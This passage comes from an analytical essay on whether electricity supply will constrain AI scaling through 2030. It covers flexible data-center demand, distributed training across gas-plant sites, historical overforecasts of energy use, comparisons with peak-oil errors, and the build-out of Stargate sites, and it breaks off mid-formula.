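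The 0.25 percent limit is equivalent to 22 hours of full shutdown a year, or 44 hours if a data center cuts its use by half each time. The average interruption would last 1.7 hours at that limit and 2.5 hours at the 1 percent limit.

The cuts would leave expensive chips idle, but at 0.25 percent the loss is small. Hardware and buildings on the $24 billion site cost $4.8 billion a year, and 0.25 percent of that is $12 million. Even at 1 percent, the loss would be $48 million. A company that didn't want to interrupt its work at all could install a two-hour battery, which would cost $400 million at the price assumed above, less than 2 percent of the cost of the site. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* also argues that companies can pause AI work much more easily than ordinary cloud services. This is more plausible for training than for answering users, many of whom will be at work on the hot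 afternoons when the grid is short of power.

If the cuts cost so little, it is strange that more data centers haven't offered them. Ostrovsky concedes that they would already be doing so if it were easy. The rules are part of the reason. *Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that markets can pay generators to produce less when there is too much electricity, but have no equivalent framework for rewarding large users who cut demand when there is too little. Planners also calculate the cost of a connection as if every user drew full power at once, so a data center that promised to be flexible could still face the same bill and wait as any other. Regulators could change this without any new equipment, but they may not do so quickly.

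The estimate is also a poor guide to whether a particular substation or line has room, because it compares demand across a whole area with the capacity planners have prepared. Gillett argues that the United States already has enough electricity for its data centers and that the difficulty is getting it to them. At a limit of 0.5 percent, the Duke researchers found the most room in PJM's area, with 18 gigawatts, according to S&P Global. PJM is also where capacity prices rose most. Both can be true because PJM is short of power at the peak, when flexible users would cut back. But an area-wide total doesn't identify a site where a company could connect next year.

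The 76 gigawatts of spare capacity would cover the just over 50 gigawatts that EPRI projects for US AI in 2030, provided other new users didn't take it first. Once that capacity was used up, even flexible data centers would need new supply.

### Training across distant sites

If the biggest training runs need ten gigawatts by 2030, companies might find that much power across the country but not at any one site. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about seven gigawatts, and the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry six or seven gigawatts over long distances.

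Epoch AI's answer, in an October 2025 design, is to divide the training run among data centers beside 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect the sites. Together, the data centers would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete a run 100 times larger than Grok 4's in around 100 days.

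The method is called data parallelism. In training, computers process a batch of data, calculate how to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), apply the changes and start the next batch. In Epoch AI's design, every site has a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then exchange their calculated changes, combine them and make the same update. Most of the work happens within each site, but the next batch may have to wait for the exchange.

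The size of the training run determines how much time is available for each exchange. Epoch AI assumes 2,000 trillion tokens (small chunks of text or other material) of training data, processed in batches of 1.1 billion. That requires about 1.8 million updates, one per batch. To finish in 100 days, each update can take 4.8 seconds. Keeping the delay to 5 percent limits each exchange to about a quarter of a second.

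Distance uses up little of that, because a signal in fiber covers the 4,800 kilometers in 24 milliseconds. Sending the data takes longer. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and at 16 bits each the changes add up to 1.15 million gigabits. A connection that carries six million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, would transmit them in 0.19 seconds. The whole exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, and the run would finish at most five days late.

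Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion cost of the buildings. Smaller versions already exist. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a similar method with a much smaller model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

The calculation is strong evidence that distance is not the obstacle, but it is less certain that the power will be available. Epoch AI acknowledges that these plants are unlikely to be ready to supply so much capacity and uses them as a rough guide to what is nearby. Rock Springs in Maryland, the site with the most spare capacity, produces just 2 percent of what it could over a year because it runs only when local demand peaks. A data center there would have to shut down or find other power at those times. Epoch AI also says that connection requests above 200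 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and all 23 sites are above that size. Dividing the load among sites makes it easier to place, but each connection request might still take almost five years.

A network also has more points of failure than a single campus, and its fiber would need permits in many states. New training methods might require more communication than the links could carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to connect several of them once they need more than about ten gigawatts. Epoch AI's later article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a training run of that size as ten blocks of a gigawatt each.

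Spreading the work across 23 sites would also limit the damage from any one refusal, because a county that rejected a site would remove only a few hundred megawatts, whereas rejecting a ten-gigawatt campus can stop the whole project. However, the company would need approval in many more places, and local voters have recently rejected most of the data centers put to them.

### Sources that would come later

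Spending on new nuclear plants and data centers in orbit could eventually ease a power shortage, but neither is likely to supply much power by 2030. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, nuclear energy will meet a growing share of AI's demand after 2030, but the necessary infrastructure takes far longer to build than data centers do. SpaceX has asked US regulators to approve solar-powered data centers on satellites, according to Suzuki Shoten's *AI Competition Shifts from Models to Power Grids*, a blog post that cites Reuters. The post describes the idea as a concept and gives no date for when it would start producing electricity.

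### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, supports the optimists. It gives the same range as EPRI for the largest training runs in 2030, 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to the report, US efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centers in different regions are probably enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts, and energy "will likely not prevent compute scaling" before the end of the decade.

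The wording allows for delays and higher prices, since scaling can continue despite both. Ten gigawatts is the middle of the range, and the experts don't explain what would happen if companies needed 16. They cite a single source for their conclusion about supply, so their endorsement adds little new evidence, though it carries some weight because they had no obvious reason to favor either side. Their judgment also concerns the largest individual training runs, while AI companies need power for all their other computing too, including the inference that pays for the training.

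### When every buyer needs the same parts

Each option looks stronger on its own than when everyone uses all of them, because they draw on some of the same plants and equipment. The gas plants in Epoch AI's network are part of the spare capacity that the Duke researchers counted, so adding the ten gigawatts to the 76 would count some plants twice. Off-grid solar may need gas generators as backup. Nearly every large site needs transformers, whether its electricity comes from the grid or from the company's own plant. An OpenAI manager told The Information in 2025 that transformers had been so hard to get that the company almost considered assembling its own.

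When factories can make only so many turbines or transformers in a year, the highest bidders get them. AI companies can outbid most utilities and manufacturers, so their supply can grow for a while even if the total doesn't. Other customers would wait longer or pay more, and some would complain to the officials who issue permits. Outbidding also stops working once AI companies are bidding mainly against each other. After that, more spending produces more power only if suppliers expand in response.

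Equipment suppliers have reason to be cautious about expanding, because the last boom left them with too much capacity. US companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, and then the expected demand disappeared. By 2005 the transformer maker ABB was closing facilities and laying off a tenth of the staff in that business. ABB's chief executive called overcapacity the industry's biggest problem. A manufacturer that builds a factory for AI customers today takes the same risk, because the factory will need orders long after the current rush ends.

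AI companies could take over some of that risk by paying in advance or signing long contracts. Horton recommends something similar. She wants them to invest much more in energy infrastructure now, so that supply can keep growing in the 2030s. She disagrees with the optimists mainly about timing. Ostrovsky expects supply to rise as demand does, while Horton thinks that companies must pay years before they need the power, and that many have left it late. She cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of data center campuses planned for 2026 were under construction, although the industry was spending an estimated $800 billion a year. Some of those projects may have been speculative or short of chips, so it's unclear from the figure how much of the delay was due to power.

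## The view that electricity demand is being overestimated

Data centers may never need as much electricity as utilities and AI companies expect. The shortage would then disappear, and the problem would be paying for power plants that nobody needs. The best-known supporter of this view is Amory Lovins, who has argued for energy efficiency since the 1970s. He begins his case with a forecast from 1999.

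### Half the grid for computers

In a May 1999 *Forbes* article, columnist Peter Huber and energy analyst Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity and that all computers used about 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity "within the next decade". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) contains the article and the argument that followed. Later accounts, including *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025), often give the date as 2020, which makes the forecast look less extreme than it was.

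Mills had done the calculation for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal industry association. He divided the internet's equipment into eight categories and multiplied the number of devices in each by their power and hours of use. The total was 295 terawatt-hours a year, or 8 percent of US electricity. According to *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002), he raised the figure from 8 to 13 percent by misunderstanding an earlier paper by Koomey. He raised it from 13 percent to half by assuming that electricity use would grow about as fast as spending on the equipment.

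Jonathan Koomey worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where researchers had been measuring office equipment for years. In December 1999 he and four colleagues went through Mills's categories one by one. Their corrections, in Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, reduced the total by a factor of about eight. These are the five largest categories, in terawatt-hours a year:

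| | Mills | Koomey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 |

Mills had assumed that each mainframe used 250 kilowatts, including cooling. The mainframe he cited as an example of the latest technology had a maximum rating of 6.4 kilowatts, and Koomey's group allowed 19 kilowatts for a whole installation. Mills estimated the number of web servers by counting web sites, although one server can host dozens of sites. He also assumed that a PC and its accessories used 1,000 watts, while the group considered 200 watts generous.

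Mills had a partial defense of his PC estimate. He had assumed that people ran their PCs for only 12 hours a week, and at 1,000 watts that comes to about 620 kilowatt-hours a year. A PC that draws 60 watts around the clock uses 525. His errors in power and hours therefore roughly cancel in an estimate of a PC's total electricity use. But Mills was estimating the internet's share, and a PC that stays on all week spends little of that time online. The defense also doesn't apply to mainframes, his largest category.

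Mills also complained that his critics had no total of their own, which was true until the laboratory produced one. *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the U.S.* put direct use at 74 terawatt-hours at the end of 1999, or 2 percent of the country's electricity. Adding telecommunications and manufacturing brought the share to 3 percent, about a quarter of what Mills had claimed, as Koomey (2000) pointed out in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*.

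Koomey and colleagues tested the forecast itself with simple arithmetic. They assumed that computers would use half of the total electricity the government projected for 2010. All other uses would have had to shrink by about a third in 11 years, while the number of households grew by 12 percent and industrial output by 32 percent. Growth in electricity sales had actually slowed as the internet spread, from 2.6 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1 percent after 1995.

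Few people checked the arithmetic. Researchers at five investment banks accepted the forecast, and George W. Bush repeated the 8 percent figure at a campaign stop in Michigan, according to Interactive Week. Lovins says such expectations helped cause the power plant boom that ended in overcapacity in the early 2000s. He dates the boom's first orders to 1997, so the *Forbes* article can't have started it, but may have prolonged it.

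Data centers used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018, nearly a decade after the date by which computers were forecast to use half. That figure leaves out PCs and phone networks, but including them would not bring the total close to half.

### Energy forecasts for the year 2000

One bad forecast proves little about forecasters in general. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed long-range forecasts of US energy use, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. Many of them ended in 2000, so by 2002 they were easy to check against that year's actual use of about 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a million trillion joules).

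| Forecast | Published | Exajoules in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, a research institute | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, for the US government | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised after the oil embargo | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, economists | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

In 1979, the Department of Energy compiled dozens of energy forecasts, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Craig and colleagues mention one exception, a scenario by Lovins that the department had left out.

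Dupree and West had extended the previous two decades' growth of 3.6 percent a year. Berkeley Lab's summary of the review explains that such forecasts don't identify what causes a trend, so they can't account for changes in those causes. After the 1973 embargo, Americans responded to higher prices by using energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped growing in step with the economy.

Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast was wrong even though they got prices about right. They assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2000, both close to the actual averages. Later researchers found that models of this type matched actual energy use only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. The models had underestimated how much technology would change at ordinary prices.

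These figures cover all kinds of energy, but forecasters made a similar mistake about electricity. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr observed that the share of US energy going into power plants had grown by 2.6 percent a year for decades, which implied a share of 50 percent by 2000. The actual share was 33 percent. The California Energy Commission did better in the 1970s by looking at what people used electricity for. Nearly every home in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning, so the commission correctly expected demand to grow more slowly.

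Counting wrong forecasts makes the record look worse than it is. Most of the forecasters missed the same event, the economy's response to the oil shocks, so their errors are closer to one large mistake than to dozens of separate ones. Forecasts were also sometimes too low. The 1963 forecast underestimated demand in the 1960s and was about right for 1980 only because growth later slowed.

Utilities have continued to overestimate demand, however. A review by RMI, the energy institute Lovins co-founded, found that from 2006 to 2023 US utility planners' forecasts were on average 8 percent too high after five years and 17 percent too high after ten. Utilities have some reason to overestimate, since they earn a return on what they build. Their forecasts have also risen quickly. In January 2021 their plans implied that demand would grow by a total of 7 percent between 2023 and 2035, and by December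 2024 the implied growth had risen to 20 percent.

### Why data centers' use stayed flat, and why it rose

Computing in the world's data centers grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6 percent, according to Lovins. The electricity needed for each unit of computing therefore fell by 84 percent, or about 20 percent a year. In the United States, data centers' electricity use was also nearly flat for much of the decade.

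Part of the saving came from cooling. In 2007, large data centers used 150 units of electricity for cooling for every 100 that the servers used. By 2024 the average was 56. That change alone reduces the total from 250 units to 156, or by 38 percent. Chips also did more work per watt, and companies moved much of their computing from small server rooms, where machines often sat idle, to large shared centers that used their machines more fully.

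These savings could offset growth in computing of about 26 percent a year, the average from 2010 to 2018. They can't offset AI's recent growth, because computing capacity at the largest sites has grown far faster than chips have improved. There is also less cooling load left to remove. Eliminating the rest would cut a data center's electricity use by 36 percent, but only once. By 2023 data centers were using 4.4 percent of US electricity, more than twice their share five years earlier.

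Lovins plays down the increase since then, writing that the share "crept up from 4.4% to 4.5%" in 2024. But the 4.4 percent is Berkeley Lab's estimate, and the 4.5 percent is based on one from the International Energy Agency (IEA). IEA figures show that US data centers used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is 29 terawatt-hours, or 19 percent, more than in 2023.

### Who pays for plants that nobody needs

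Lovins's financial argument doesn't depend on how fast demand is growing now. A gas plant takes longer to build than a data center and then needs 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, so its owner is betting that the data center will open and keep buying power for decades. Lovins thinks hundreds of billions of dollars could go into unnecessary plants and power lines.

If a plant's owner sells power on the open market, its investors bear the loss, but a regulated utility can usually recover the cost of an approved plant from its customers. Lovins reports that Georgia and Louisiana had each just approved about $3 billion in new fossil-fuel plants. Suppose a utility with two million customers spends that much on plants for data centers and plans to recover the money over 30 years. If the data centers close after ten years and nobody else needs the power, about $2 billion is left to recover, or $1,000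 per customer before interest.

The three main US credit-rating agencies share Lovins's concern. In 2024 they warned that data centers might use far less power than their developers had announced, and that residential customers could pay too much. The risk is greater where a few companies account for most of the demand. At Dominion Energy Virginia, five firms made up 80 percent of the projected growth from data centers, so a change of plan at one of them could make the whole forecast wrong.

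He proposes that state regulators require developers to guarantee their payments for power with a bond or insurance. An insurer would then have to price the risk that a data center fails or never opens. Those prices would also help forecasters, because an insurer that misjudged the odds would lose money.

Other parts of Lovins's argument are weaker. He expects the energy needed for each AI answer to fall by perhaps 75 percent a year, which would leave plants idle unless use quadrupled annually. That rate comes largely from computer scientist Bill Joy's 1999 guess that AI would become a trillion times more efficient by about 2035. Lovins also doubted that AI companies would find enough paying customers, but their revenue has since grown very quickly. He has interests of his own, because he advises a maker of power line conductors and has promoted efficiency and renewable energy for decades.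 He was right about energy use in 2000 and about the internet, but he consistently expects low demand, so he would be right whenever demand turned out to be low.

### Requests for power that nobody will use

In October 2025, data centers were requesting 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, according to Works in Progress. Eight months earlier, they were requesting 41 gigawatts. The grid's record demand from all customers is 85.9 gigawatts.

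Developers can't build all 143.5 gigawatts of these Texas data centers soon. At $24 billion to $33 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $3.4 trillion to $4.7 trillion. That equals four to six years of spending by the whole industry at its estimated 2026 rate of $800 billion a year.

Requests multiply because they are usually free or cheap. A developer planning one data center may apply in several places and build wherever a utility answers first. Some landowners apply because a site with a power connection is worth more to a data center company. Large technology companies spread requests across regions in case some utilities are slow, and they may ask for more power than they need in the long run. Long waits add to the problem by giving developers more reason to apply early and file more requests.

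Duplicate requests for power are hard to remove from a forecast. If a company requests one gigawatt in each of five states but intends to build in only one, the national total is four gigawatts too high. Each utility sees a single request from a credible customer and can't tell whether the company will build there. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits, proof that the applicant has land, and disclosure of duplicate requests.

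Works in Progress reports that applicants eventually withdrew 72 percent of the grid connection requests they had made since 2000. That figure almost certainly describes power plants, whose developers drop out for different reasons than data center companies do. Nearly 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came just after the developer saw the first estimate of what grid upgrades would cost. A data center company may find the same bill easy to pay, because power is a small part of its costs, but it may still withdraw a request because it has four more elsewhere.

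Large users have no comparable record, because there were few of them until recently. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics, only 26 facilities larger than 300 megawatts connected to US grids in the past 60 years, and 20 were hydroelectric plants that store energy by pumping water uphill. The best substitute is the judgment of people in the industry. A former Microsoft vice president for energy said that the utility American Electric Power had requests for 80 to 90 gigawatts, of which only about 15 were likely to be real.

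Demand would still be large even if most of the Texas requests fell through. If 72 percent of them did, 40 gigawatts would remain. If the share of real projects in Texas matched that estimate for American Electric Power, about 25 gigawatts would remain, nearly 30 percent of the state's record peak. The size of the queue is poor evidence of a shortage, but Texas could still run short of power.

### The reply from actual use and construction

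People who expect high demand can point to data centers that already exist or are under construction. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which Mills went on to direct, favors building more gas plants, but its evidence is better than his was in 1999. It reports that only 1.6 percent of US data center space was vacant in 2025, a record low, and that tenants had already leased three-quarters of the space under construction. By contrast, in 2002, after the internet boom, 97 percent of newly laid optical fiber was still unused.

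Low vacancy shows that companies want the space now, but it doesn't show that they will want several times as much in 2030. A lease signed in advance is stronger evidence because the tenant has promised to pay, though a tenant with weak finances may be unable to keep that promise.

The center also counts more than 75 gigawatts of US data centers that were under construction or had permits in mid-2025, and it treats this as a minimum for 2030. This assumes that new projects will make up for any that developers delay or cancel, which may be wrong. Still, the count is a far better guide than the connection queues, in which developers were requesting about twice as much power in Texas alone a few months later.

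Low forecasts have been wrong too. EPRI's figure for the world's AI capacity in 2025, for example, was a third of Epoch AI's later estimate. Lovins thought data centers might plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in US electricity use during the rest of the decade, and considered the IEA's projection of 62 percent much too high. Data centers accounted for a little over a third of the growth in 2024, after adjusting for weather. That is between the two forecasts, but a single year can't settle the question.

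Another way to test official projections is to compare the yearly growth they require with recent growth. The figures for data centers' recent electricity use are also estimates, because many companies don't publish their consumption.

| Projection to 2030 | Growth required per year | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, all data centers worldwide (IEA) | 16% | 17% in 2025 |
| Electricity use, AI-focused data centers worldwide (IEA) | 25% | 50% in 2025 |
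| Electricity use, US data centers (Berkeley Lab) | about 18% | 19% in 2024 |
| Peak demand, main Texas grid (its operator) | 8% | under 1% in total, 2023–2025 |

The Berkeley Lab row assumes that total US electricity use grows by 2 percent a year while data centers' share rises from 4.4 percent in 2023 to nearly 12 percent.

None of the three projections for data centers requires growth to speed up. They could still be too high, as Dupree and West's was, if the trend changes. But anyone who thinks they are too high has to explain why growth will slow, and the IEA has already assumed that growth at AI-focused centers will halve.

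The Texas forecast is much harder to defend. The grid's operator, which includes prospective customers in its forecast, expects peak demand of 148 gigawatts in 2030. The record was 85.5 gigawatts in August 2023 and had risen only to 85.9 by the end of 2025. Past peaks are an imperfect guide, because they depend on the weather and can't reflect data centers that open in 2027. But reaching 148 gigawatts would mean adding about 12 gigawatts a year for five years. The National Center for Energy Analytics estimates that the entire United States added more than 10 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, and the growth rates it gives imply only about 6. Factories and cryptocurrency miners account for some of the expected growth in Texas, but probably not enough to make up the difference. The operator also warns that it will run short of power in the summer of 2028, but that warning presumably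 rests on similar assumptions about new customers, so it is weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears.

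## Whether forecasts of an AI power limit repeat the oil errors

The Texas grid operator probably went wrong by counting customers who will never turn up. The peak oil forecasters made different mistakes. They treated the known supply as fixed, left out price, assumed that technology would hardly change and extended a single growth rate. When a predicted date passed, some chose a later one without explaining the miss. We can check today's power forecasts for each of these errors. Some are two years old, so we can also compare them with what companies have built since.

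### Five oil errors in the power forecasts

The insurance broker Howden came closest to Hubbert's approach of assuming a fixed supply. It estimated that data centers would need to get up to 58 percent of their power from outside the grid, mostly because it assumed their share of grid capacity would stay at 5 percent. Hubbert's forecast of a US oil peak in 1965 similarly depended on his assumption that only 150 billion barrels could ever be recovered.

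*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), a report by Epoch AI, makes a milder version of the same assumption. To find out whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year, the researchers estimated how much power, how many chips and how much training data companies could get by 2030. They concluded that power would probably run short first. They assumed the power supply would grow, but only as fast as utilities and independent analysts then expected. They called this conservative, and added that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead. Laherrère similarly made his 1999 oil forecast depend on a price of $20 a barrel.

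Developers have since planned a great deal of supply that no utility forecast in 2024. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, well above the 110 gigawatts of off-grid power that Howden considered unlikely. Texas, the center of this activity, has issued permits for only about 26 gigawatts. Counting all 177 gigawatts as supply would be the opposite mistake, overestimating supply as one would by counting all the oil in the Bakken.

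Morgan Stanley's forecast of a power shortfall allows for new supply but holds demand fixed at 97 gigawatts, even though a company that can't get power on time may build less or build elsewhere.

The 2024 report handled price better than Hubbert did, but price has no effect on its final answer. Epoch AI's researchers calculated that paying to build and run new gas plants with carbon capture would raise the cost of AI companies' chips by about 20 percent. By 2030 the increase would be about 40 percent. A dollar would then buy eight times as much computing, but chips would be only four times as efficient, so each dollar's worth of chips would need twice as much power. The researchers judged even 40 percent affordable. They still kept supply at the level utilities forecast, because they doubted that money could do much to speed up transmission lines that take ten years to complete. Howden's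 result also doesn't depend on price.

Most power forecasters allow for better chips. Epoch AI expected the largest training run of 2030 to use 5,000 times as much computing as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to train. More efficient chips would cut the power required to a quarter, 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic would halve it, and training for three times as long would cut it to a third. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

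The researchers were less imaginative about power plants. They looked for power stations large enough to supply a data center next door, noted that the latest ones above three gigawatts had taken about five years to build, and thought it unlikely that any planned station could serve a data center of that size by 2030. Developers have instead assembled large plants from small machines. In November 2026, Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines at a campus for OpenAI, as Thomas (2026) reported in the *Cleanview Newsletter*. The engines produce about four megawatts each and have a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. The forecast could still be right, since the plant is unfinished and its capacity is below three gigawatts. But the five-year construction time for a conventional station is no longer a good reason to believe the forecast.

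Extending a single growth rate would probably overestimate the future capacity of the largest data center. Epoch AI estimates that computing equipment at the largest site had a capacity of 237 megawatts in August 2024 and 946 megawatts in June 2026. If that capacity doubled every ten months, it would reach about 4.7 gigawatts by May 2028. But Epoch AI also tracks the sites that companies are building, and the largest is planned to have 2.3 gigawatts by then, which implies a doubling time of about 18 months.

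The slowdown may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only after construction starts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data center in Memphis where xAI began clearing land in February 2025 and had 946 megawatts less than 16 months later. Another company could begin a site in early 2027 and still take the record by May 2028.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a different argument against extending the trend. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If they quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's total tripled, a 20 percent share would reach about 80 percent in five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure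 every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This forecast is better than simply extending the trend because it identifies what would end the trend and roughly when.

It is too early to accuse most power forecasters of postponing their predicted limits, since most of their dates are 2028 or 2030. Some have changed their minds, though. In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on AI scaling, but in December 2025 four of its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The change is fairly easy to understand because the earlier report stated the assumption about supply that the later essay disputes. Jensen Huang's claim that every future data center will be power-limited has no date by which to check it.

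### Claims from 2024 and the sites of late 2026

Comparing old forecasts with real sites requires care with units. Epoch AI usually measures IT power, the capacity needed for computing hardware. The whole facility needs roughly 20 to 40 percent more for cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI bases its estimates largely on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

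Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that single campuses of one to five gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030. In early November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at 1,037 megawatts of IT power, Colossus 2 at 946, and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. A newer Epoch AI ranking puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. The industry reached the low end of the forecast range about four years before 2030.

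By 2024, the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, had said that a site for a five-gigawatt data center would be hard to find but that sites for one gigawatt existed. That has been right so far, but it is too early to judge forecasts about the largest sites. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a campus planned for ten gigawatts, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), but the lease is weak evidence of when the campus will have power.

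The forecast for the United States as a whole looks too low. Epoch AI started from three gigawatts of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and expected roughly 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030, which implies growth of 47 percent a year. At that rate, capacity would have reached 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the whole world had 30 gigawatts at that date. If about half was in the United States, as EPRI had assumed in its projection, the country had 15 gigawatts, more than twice what the forecast implied. The starting figure may cover only computing equipment, but cooling and other overhead are too small to explain the whole difference.

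A simpler calculation also circulated in 2024. If an average of five million H100 chips went into use in the United States each year from 2024 to 2026, and each needed two kilowatts including overhead, the chips would need 30 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about 6 percent of average US generation. Its proponents argued that gas plants take two or three years to build, so construction would have to start at once to avoid a shortfall.

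The demand figure may be only moderately too high. If the country had 15 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 and added 50% in 2026, it would have about 22. The mistake was to compare new demand with average generation. Critics noted at the time that US power plants could produce far more than their average output, so a shortage would arise only at peak hours. Most of the new data centers did get power. Supply at peak hours was a real problem, though, and it helps explain why the cost of PJM's capacity auction rose almost sevenfold.

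Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 remark that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy is harder to score. Meta's Prometheus site now has 676 megawatts of IT power, so any shortage did not stop the company from building bigger clusters. A shortage could still have delayed them, but to measure the delay we would need to know what Meta would have built with unlimited power.

The same difficulty applies to the claim that power would limit AI growth before chips did. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If power was its scarcest input in those years, the shortage still allowed capacity to roughly triple each year. In 2026 the industry has been short of memory chips as well as grid connections, and the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent by May. The higher price shows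 that computing is scarce, but not which input is limiting it.

### Stargate's progress

Stargate is the best single test of how quickly companies can turn plans into powered sites. The 2024 report cited press accounts of a tentative plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for one campus, called Stargate, that would need several gigawatts in 2028 and up to five by 2030. The name now refers to a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, with seven US sites instead of one. These are the sites and their planned total capacity, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026):

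| Site | Planned gigawatts | Main power source | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | On-site gas and grid | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | On-site, type unknown | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Grid | Late 2028 |
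| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Grid | Unknown |

The four sites that will generate at least some of their own electricity account for about two-thirds of the planned capacity. Epoch AI expects on-site gas to save time but raise costs. The utilities' forecasts that Epoch AI relied on in 2024 included none of these on-site plants.

Only Abilene is operating. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, workers began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first of eight identical buildings was running by late September 2025, with 103 megawatts of IT power. On September 10, 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, but it inferred that date from how long an earlier building took, and Oracle hasn't confirmed it. If the estimate is right,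 the site took 29 months and finished about a month late.

Power doesn't seem to have limited how quickly the Abilene site came online. In satellite images from January 2026, a one-gigawatt substation looked nearly finished when only two buildings were running, and the on-site gas plant looked complete by March. The images don't prove that power was sufficient, because a substation can be ready before the grid can supply it fully. But the later buildings still needed cooling equipment and interior work after most of the visible power equipment was in place.

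Even at this closely watched site, estimates of capacity have been badly wrong. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was operating at 0.6 gigawatts. On April 22 Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, and the next day Epoch AI cut its figure to 0.3 gigawatts, roughly the total for 200 megawatts of IT power plus cooling. A forecaster testing a power limit in the week before the correction would have overestimated Stargate's progress by a factor of two. However, Epoch AI dates its updates and gives the evidence for each step, which peak oil forecasters seldom did when they raised their totals.

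Several of Stargate's own promises are still open. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*, the partners announced in September 2025 that the sites in Ohio and Milam County would offer 1.5 gigawatts in 18 months, or by about March 2027. They will probably miss that deadline. In April 2026 workers were still framing and roofing the first building in Milam County, and Epoch AI expected the full site to be ready more than a year and a half late. The partners also planned to add 600 megawatts at Abilene, but OpenAI later decided to put its extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has taken an adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the change of plan isn't evidence that the location ran out of power.

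The sites due in 2028 will be a harder test. VoltaGrid's first permit for Shackelford County covered less than half of the power the campus needs, and the company got a larger one only after Texas had paused such approvals for two months. Gina Hinojosa, the state's governor-elect, said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until new rules were in place. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projects completion in the fourth quarter of 2028, but its site is almost certainly the one where regulators blocked a gas pipeline permit and Oracle invoked force majeure.

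### Doubling times and lead times

If demand for power doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a fixed supply is:

doubling time × log₂(available power / present demand)

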